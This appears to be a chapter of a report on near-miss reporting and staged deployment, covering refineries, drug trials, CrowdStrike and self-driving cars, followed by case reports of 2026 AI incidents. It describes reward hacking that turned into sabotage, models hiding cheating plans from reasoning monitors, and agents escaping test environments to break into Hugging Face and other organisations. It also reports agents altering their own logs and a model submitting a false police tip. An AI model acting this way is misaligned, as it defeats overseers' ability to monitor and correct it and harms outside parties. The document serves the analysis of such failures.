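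Even an accurate ratio would not support the conclusion that managers drew from it. Suppose a factory has 300 near misses a year, of which 290 are slips and falls and 10 are gas leaks, and only a gas leak could kill many people. If better flooring halves the slips and falls, near misses drop by 48%, to 155 a year, but the risk of an explosion stays the same.

In 2011 the consultancy BST and seven large companies examined minor injuries and found that only about a fifth had the potential to cause a serious injury or death. The earlier comparison of near midair collisions with actual collisions supports the same conclusion, since the two mostly happened in different places. Minor events can still be useful, but somebody has to show that a minor event shares a cause with the disaster before counting it as a warning.

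### Texas City: a good safety record before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that processed petrol ingredients. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid, partly because their instruments gave false readings. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that released it into the open air. A cloud of vapour formed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Most of those who died were in or near temporary offices that BP had placed close to the unit.

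The refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. That rate mainly counted events such as falls, cuts and strains, so it was a poor guide to whether the equipment could hold its contents. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that the process was safe.

The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the explosion found better warnings, including eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. Most of the tower's recent start-ups had also involved abnormally high pressure or liquid levels. BP had not investigated those start-ups as near misses, and operators had come to regard them as normal.

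A reporting system should begin with the event people fear and work back to the failures that would have to come before it, as the nuclear precursor programme does. For an AI agent that escapes its operator's control, the precursors might include using a password it was not given, switching off a log, or behaving differently when it appears to be under test. These are probably rarer than wrong answers and offensive replies, so a developer that reported only its total number of failures could appear to improve while the precursors became more common.

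### Testing for a shared cause in AI

Unlike refinery engineers, AI researchers can deliberately create a small failure and see whether a larger one follows. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time.

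Cheating on a programming test, a seemingly trivial failure, shared a cause here with much more serious misconduct. The researchers then retrained the model with a sentence telling it that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The shared cause therefore seems to have been what the model learned about cheating rather than the cheating itself, and counting the incidents of cheating would not have revealed this.

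The experiment tested only one training method, on a model that had been given information about the cheats. But it does show that how trivial a failure seems is a poor guide to whether it belongs in an incident report.

### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an AI failure alarming enough to make people act but not so bad that they can't recover. OpenAI used the term for a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who expect warning shots tend to be more willing to learn by deploying AI systems.

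Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives society time to adapt and gives developers experience they could not get in a laboratory. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, but now expected a series of steps. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the failures of one should be a good guide to the failures of the next.

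Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, organisations would therefore find out while the stakes were low. This depends on organisations waiting for that proof, which competition could discourage, and on the system behaving the same way when the stakes rise.

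Sceptics doubt that an AI's earlier behaviour will carry over once it is able to overpower its makers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can experiment only before that point, but their methods have to work after it, when a failure would be permanent. The change in the AI's situation may itself expose faults that no earlier test could have revealed.

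In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that there may be a first attempt that has to succeed, but thinks researchers can learn something before it. They can study deception and loss of control in weaker models, where mistakes are survivable. The disagreement is therefore about how much those experiments reveal about stronger models, which could vary with the type of failure.

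A capable model might also hide its faults. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares this problem to King Lear's. Lear could see how his daughters behaved while he held power, but not how they would behave once he had given it to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

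A repair can hide a fault without removing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but kept cheating. Anyone who counted incidents by reading the reasoning would have thought the repair had worked. In MacDiarmid's experiment, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

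Other repairs are harder to judge. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but some of the fall occurred because the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested.

Even an obvious warning may not lead anyone to act. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that a company would slow down or stop using its model after catching it trying to escape. He thought staff could dismiss the attempt as a fluke or an imitation of science fiction, and that a company that stopped using the model would lose ground to its rivals.

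The launch and airline studies make this doubt more plausible, because organisations responded mainly to failures that were large or obviously dangerous. A useful warning shot has to be serious enough to prompt a response but still survivable, and nothing guarantees that such a failure will come before a disaster. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that many AI failures look like ordinary work. Each satisfactory answer encourages people to check less, so these failures can weaken the checks that would have caught them. The paper offers this as a framework for thinking about risk and does not estimate how common such failures are.

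### What would count as evidence

Developers could test the optimists' view by using failures in the old model to predict, before each release, which faults the new one will have. Accurate predictions would show that lessons carry over, as would repairs that still worked in more capable models and on tasks outside the repair training. The tests would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model did not recognise them as tests.

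A serious failure would support the sceptics if the developer had been looking for milder versions and had none on record. Misconduct that disappeared from tests after a repair but continued in ordinary use would also support them. Investigators would need logs from real deployments, including use inside the company, to find such misconduct.

How companies respond to an alarming failure is easier to observe. If they delay a release, restrict a model or pay for an investigation that finds the cause, warnings are having some effect. If they change one instruction and keep to the launch date, Shlegeris's doubt looks justified.

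No record of survivable failures can show whether the first irreversible one will come without warning. Optimists expect a long series of contained incidents, but so do sceptics while models are not yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

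## Staged trials and sandboxes in medicine, finance, software and self-driving cars

Several industries try a new product on a few people before releasing it widely. Their experience helps show which failures a small trial can catch and which it will probably miss.

### How much a trial without failures proves

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer that has seen no failures in *n* uses can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

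The table shows the chance that a failure appears at least once during trials of different sizes.

| True failure rate | 1,000 uses | 100,000 uses | 3 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |

A trial of 100,000 uses would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. If the product then had a billion uses, the failure would happen about 1,000 times.

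These figures assume that early users resemble later ones, but early users are often volunteers or the company's own staff. Suppose a failure affects only children, who account for 1% of early uses. A trial of 100,000 uses then includes 1,000 by children, so the failure rate for them could be as high as 3 in 1,000 even if the trial found no failures.

The uses may not be independent either. If 50 people account for all 100,000, the trial shows little about how anyone else would use the product. Testers may also miss failures. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

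Some harms appear only at scale. One self-driving car that stops at a broken traffic light is a nuisance, but several hundred doing so at once could block ambulances. A small trial might never show this, however long it lasted.

### Medicine: what each phase can detect

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases before approval. The table's last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the largest typical number of participants in each phase, using 300 for phase 2.

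| Phase | Typical participants | Main purpose | Highest rate of a side effect that the phase could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose and see how the body handles the drug | 3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for signs of benefit and common side effects | 1% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Compare benefits and harms with a placebo or an existing treatment | 0.1% |

A drug trial is less able to detect rare side effects than its total enrollment suggests, because some participants receive a placebo or the existing treatment instead of the drug. Even a well-run phase 3 trial will usually miss a side effect that harms 1 patient in 10,000, or one that takes ten years to develop. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale.

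Many problems therefore come to light after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a finding that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The usual action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The finding matches a 2017 study of FDA-approved drugs by Nicholas Downing and colleagues. The review also cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

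A drug can receive a safety warning after approval even if its trials were well run. The warning can mean that monitoring after approval worked, although patients may have taken the drug for years before anyone recognised the danger.

### Approval on condition of further study

For some serious diseases, the FDA grants accelerated approval based on early evidence, such as tumours shrinking, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company usually has to run further trials to confirm the benefit. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that faster routes to approval often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and that studies have linked faster approval to more safety problems afterwards.

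*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and half of those drugs had their first action within 2.2 years. The 69% figure isn't comparable with the one-third figure for all new drugs because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Only six of the cancer drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

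By the end of the study, 33 of the 52 drugs had moved to full approval, 11 had left the market and 8 still had their original status. Conditional approval works as a stage only if someone completes the follow-up study and acts on the result; otherwise it just lets drugs be approved with less evidence.

*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one follow-up requirement. But a company has less reason to hurry the follow-up once it can sell the drug, since a bad result could end those sales. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still has a strong reason to start one.

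### Finance: the UK sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, pioneered the regulatory sandbox. A firm applies with a new product and explains why the product needs testing on real customers. If the FCA accepts, the firm gets a contact at the regulator and often a restricted licence, which lets it serve a limited number of customers, typically for some months. The FCA can also waive certain rules or promise not to take enforcement action over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed terms. The firm has to plan how to protect customers if the product fails, and it reports the results at the end of the test.

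Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied firms that entered the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. The regulator admitted firms in groups at different times, which helped the researchers separate the effect of entry from market-wide changes. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

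These results concern funding and growth, not whether the sandbox protected customers. The higher survival rate is ambiguous, because a sandbox that exposed harmful products well might cause more firms to close. Extra investment doesn't show that a product is safe either, since investors may value a sign that the regulator is unlikely to shut the firm down.

A study of how much harm the sandbox prevented would have to compare customer complaints, fraud or financial losses between products that went through it and similar products that did not, and follow customers long enough for later problems to appear. A six-month trial of a new type of loan can reveal a confusing app or a payment error, but may not show how many borrowers would default in a recession.

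### Software: the CrowdStrike outage

Many software companies send an update to a small group of computers before releasing it more widely. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous gas. The company compares the group's crashes and errors with normal levels. If they exceed a set limit, an automatic system can restore the previous version. Otherwise, the update goes to a larger group.

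CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, skipped these steps for an update on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required the program to check 21 items of data when the program had only 20. The program tried to read the missing item from memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

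The mismatch had been there since February. It went undetected because tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. Those updates had run on customers' machines without trouble, but they included no trials of reading the 21st item (*n* = 0), so they were no evidence that reading it was safe.

CrowdStrike's program for checking updates was written on the mistaken assumption that all 21 items would be available. The company also treated this kind of update as less risky than a new version of its software, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews. An AI developer could leave a similar gap if it released new models in stages but changed an existing model's instructions for everyone at once.

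Releasing the update to even 100 computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because it was frequent, immediate and impossible to overlook. CrowdStrike now sends these updates to successively larger groups, collects data from each group before moving to the next, and withdraws any update that causes problems. Customers can also choose when to receive updates.

Staging security updates delays protection against attacks that may already be under way, and customers in the last group wait longest. A company might reasonably shorten the stages for an urgent update, but even a short first stage would have caught this fault.

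### Self-driving cars: permits by stage

California requires companies to test self-driving cars on public roads in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the department adopted in April 2026. A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each stage for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

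Meeting the mileage requirement alone proves little about the risk of serious crashes. A type of failure that doesn't occur in 50,000 miles could still occur about once every 17,000 miles. In the US, road crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower rate.

The new rules also require data on more frequent events, including hard braking, system failures and vehicles that become stuck. These can reveal a problem much earlier if they share causes with serious crashes. The DMV can then respond without suspending the whole service, by limiting where a company operates, how many vehicles it runs, how fast they go or what weather they drive in.

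The rules also opened California to driverless trucks for the first time. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them in August 2026. The Teamsters union had sued a few days earlier to have the rules repealed.

### Crash reports without mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the current rules, which took effect in June 2025, a company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. Many less serious crashes go into monthly reports.

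A very short reporting deadline achieves little if nobody at the regulator is ready to act on the report. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA. The agency explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while its follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about notable crashes.

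Some of the other changes made the data less complete. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports criticised the decision to stop collecting reports of some crashes in which a driver-assistance system was in use and the car needed a tow. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to report. This saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them.

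The crash counts are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to submit how many vehicles they run or how many miles they drive. A company that reports more crashes may drive much further or have better equipment for detecting crashes. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should make it possible to calculate crash rates there.

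The federal order covers crashes, so it can miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause one. A self-driving car that blocks a fire engine may not hit anything, but the delay can kill someone. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government was also developing rules on how self-driving cars should behave on the road.

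### Cruise: an incomplete account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise staff met California officials to discuss the crash. According to the DMV's order, which VentureBeat quotes, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, before it dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video.

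On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the legal grounds. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the decision in effect returned it to the first stage. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software.

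Cruise had also given federal regulators an incomplete account. It agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and amended four crash reports. Prosecutors announced in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

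Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than $2 million in penalties. The case for leniency after full disclosure therefore applies to suspensions as well as fines. Regulators can also obtain the original recordings instead of relying on a company's presentation.

### Waymo: a repair that did not hold

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, it had 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It suspended freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis for a software update (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It later resumed the rides, starting in Phoenix.

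The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

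This is close to what staged deployment is supposed to achieve. The dangerous behaviour appeared before any construction worker was hurt, and the regulator restricted freeway driving while service on ordinary streets continued. But Waymo resumed carrying passengers on freeways with a repair that didn't work well enough.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, a good average record did not rule out a weakness in how the cars respond to a closed lane.

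The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. If its cars had wrongly entered 1 in every 1,000 closures they encountered, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Millions of miles on open freeways would not substitute for those encounters. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which could provide some of this evidence at lower risk.

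### What a stage needs in order to teach anything

A company needs to decide which outcome to measure and what to compare it with. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* includes a follow-up study in which 40% of patients had some kind of medical problem while taking the drug. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many of them would have fallen ill without the drug.

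The company should also set a stopping rule before the stage begins, because managers who have announced a launch may find reasons to dismiss bad results. Suppose an update goes to 10,000 computers, about 10 of which would normally crash in a day, and the company decides to withdraw it if 20 or more crash that day. If crashes occur independently, the company would withdraw an update that tripled the crash rate about 98% of the time, and a harmless one less than 1% of the time. Writing the rule down also lets the company see what the stage will probably miss, such as an update that raised the crash rate by a fifth, which it would withdraw only about 2% of the time.

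It also matters who applies the rule. Many large drug trials have an independent committee that examines the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The drug company's managers usually don't see those results, so they have less opportunity to explain them away.

A stage has to include enough uses of the kind that might fail and last long enough for harm to appear. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers at intervals of about ten minutes. All six became critically ill within hours, though they survived. The trial was small, but the other five had already received the drug before the first man's reaction was clear. Waiting a day after the first dose would probably have spared them.

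Finally, the company needs a way to reverse a release that still works after a failure. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within about 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Companies need to learn more before releases that are harder to reverse, and some releases can't be reversed at all. A drug company can stop selling a drug but can't undo an injury, and an AI developer can't recall copies of a model that anyone was free to download.

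## Case reports: how the AI failures of 2026 were found and disclosed

In 2026, several AI models broke into outside computer systems or sent unwanted forms to public authorities during early testing, which staged deployment assumes is the safest part of a release. The records show how each failure happened and which step between noticing and fixing it failed. The table compares the three best-documented cases.

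| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Claude's break-ins during security tests | Claude's form submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents broke into another company's servers, 11–13 July | Models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents, the first in January | Models sent a false tip to police in July and 20 visa applications in May and August |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, by searching old records | Anthropic |
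| Time to detection | Days for Hugging Face, about a week for OpenAI | About three months for an April incident, about seven for the January one | About ten weeks for the police tip |
| When outsiders heard | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July and 9 September | Police on 7 October, the public on 9 October |
| Who investigated | Both companies, outside advisers, METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic and its testing partner, with a METR review planned | Anthropic |
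| What the developer shared | A long technical report with a dated timeline | An account of each incident | A short account that named no organisations |
| What changed | Monitoring, isolation and rules for stopping a test | Automatic blocking and wider searches of records | No live internet access in internal evaluations for now |

### Three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent has to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness. The agents worked in an isolated test environment, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. They could install software from an internal server, but they also used the server to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended.

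According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file. OpenAI later found two earlier signs in its records. Agents had written a file to the server on 20 April, and on 8 May one had tried and failed to reach the internet through the server.

Staff came across the agents' activity three times before the break-in:

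- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the server. Staff investigated the next day and found signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

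OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told the software's supplier about the main flaw. It resumed the security tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the repair, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and later that day they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code and data.

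The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each knew part of what had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not realise that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They repaired a damaged server, but the agents still had a reason to look for another way out. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from those 198.

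The decision of 27 June looks like a mistake even allowing for hindsight, because the staff already knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved. A fair judgement of the staff would also need the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, since the important warnings are easy to pick out afterwards.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but its summary, published the same day, uses "should", which is closer to an admission of fault. The company had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena earlier that week.

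### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible.

During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It had to run a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment or staff to do that.

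OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their evidence. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

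This discovery was partly luck. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and that attack, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, set off the alert of 19 July. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what the agents had done elsewhere.

Press accounts differ on the timing. The dated records of OpenAI and Hugging Face put only nine days between the start of the intrusion and the call on 20 July. They contradict Wheatley (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later.

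### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of it. It also paused a type of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. These steps slowed the company in a competitive market, so this warning had more effect than Shlegeris expected an escape attempt to have. But OpenAI took them only after a break-in at another company, and the three earlier warnings had led to a two-day interruption at most.

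A new rule covers the decision that went wrong in June. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff knew the June alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI's system had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make these monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on a new kind of failure.

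### An outside investigation by invitation

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company had planned a visit of about two days, but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

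The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained an answer legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

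Investigators of AI failures depend on logs, but in about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, the agents had made part of the log show a different command from the one they ran. The changes were small, but investigators can no longer assume that a capable agent's log is accurate. METR also had to use AI agents to read most of the material, because there was far too much for three people, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

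OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded the events during training in May, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's explanation of why the early warnings led to no action therefore has no independent confirmation.

Journalists have found further evidence. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account of earlier warning signs, including an agent's notes on how to get around internal restrictions. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped test environments before.

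METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because it needs no invitation to investigate an air accident.

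OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face released in July, which included code and evidence from its systems. The missing instructions matter for a root-cause analysis because clearer limits on what the agents could attack might have changed what they did.

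### A rival searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure was public, so its rival Anthropic learned of it, whereas the 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles never got beyond one airline. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking 141,006 past security tests for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred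 rows of real data.

Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected its attackers quickly, but these cases suggest developers can't rely on victims to tell them about their models' failures. One incident dated from April. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticised the three-month delay in finding it and complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information they had requested.

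The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for METR to review, when it discovered that some tests had been online without its knowledge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, though Claude may have missed some if it is not good at recognising its own misconduct.

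The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 tests, or about 1 in 23,500. This is not a reliable estimate of Claude's failure rate, because four of the six tests used the same scenario and so were not independent, and the search had left out some tests that were online. It also doesn't measure failures in other kinds of work.

The cases also can't show whether newer models behave better. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents that differed in many other ways.

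The search led to repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other companies had similar problems. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

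### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

The July search was designed to find cases where a model escapes a sealed environment and attacks someone, so it was less suited to finding a model that misuses an ordinary website it is free to visit.

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled it in, claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists actions Anthropic had prohibited, such as creating accounts, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic had not told Claude to avoid submitting forms.

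The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. The department didn't know about the tip until Anthropic disclosed it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected it in late September, so the company took about ten weeks to find the failure and at most two or three more to tell the police. A rule requiring prompt notice after discovery could have shortened only those last few weeks. Anthropic would have needed to check its tests as they ran to find the failure sooner.

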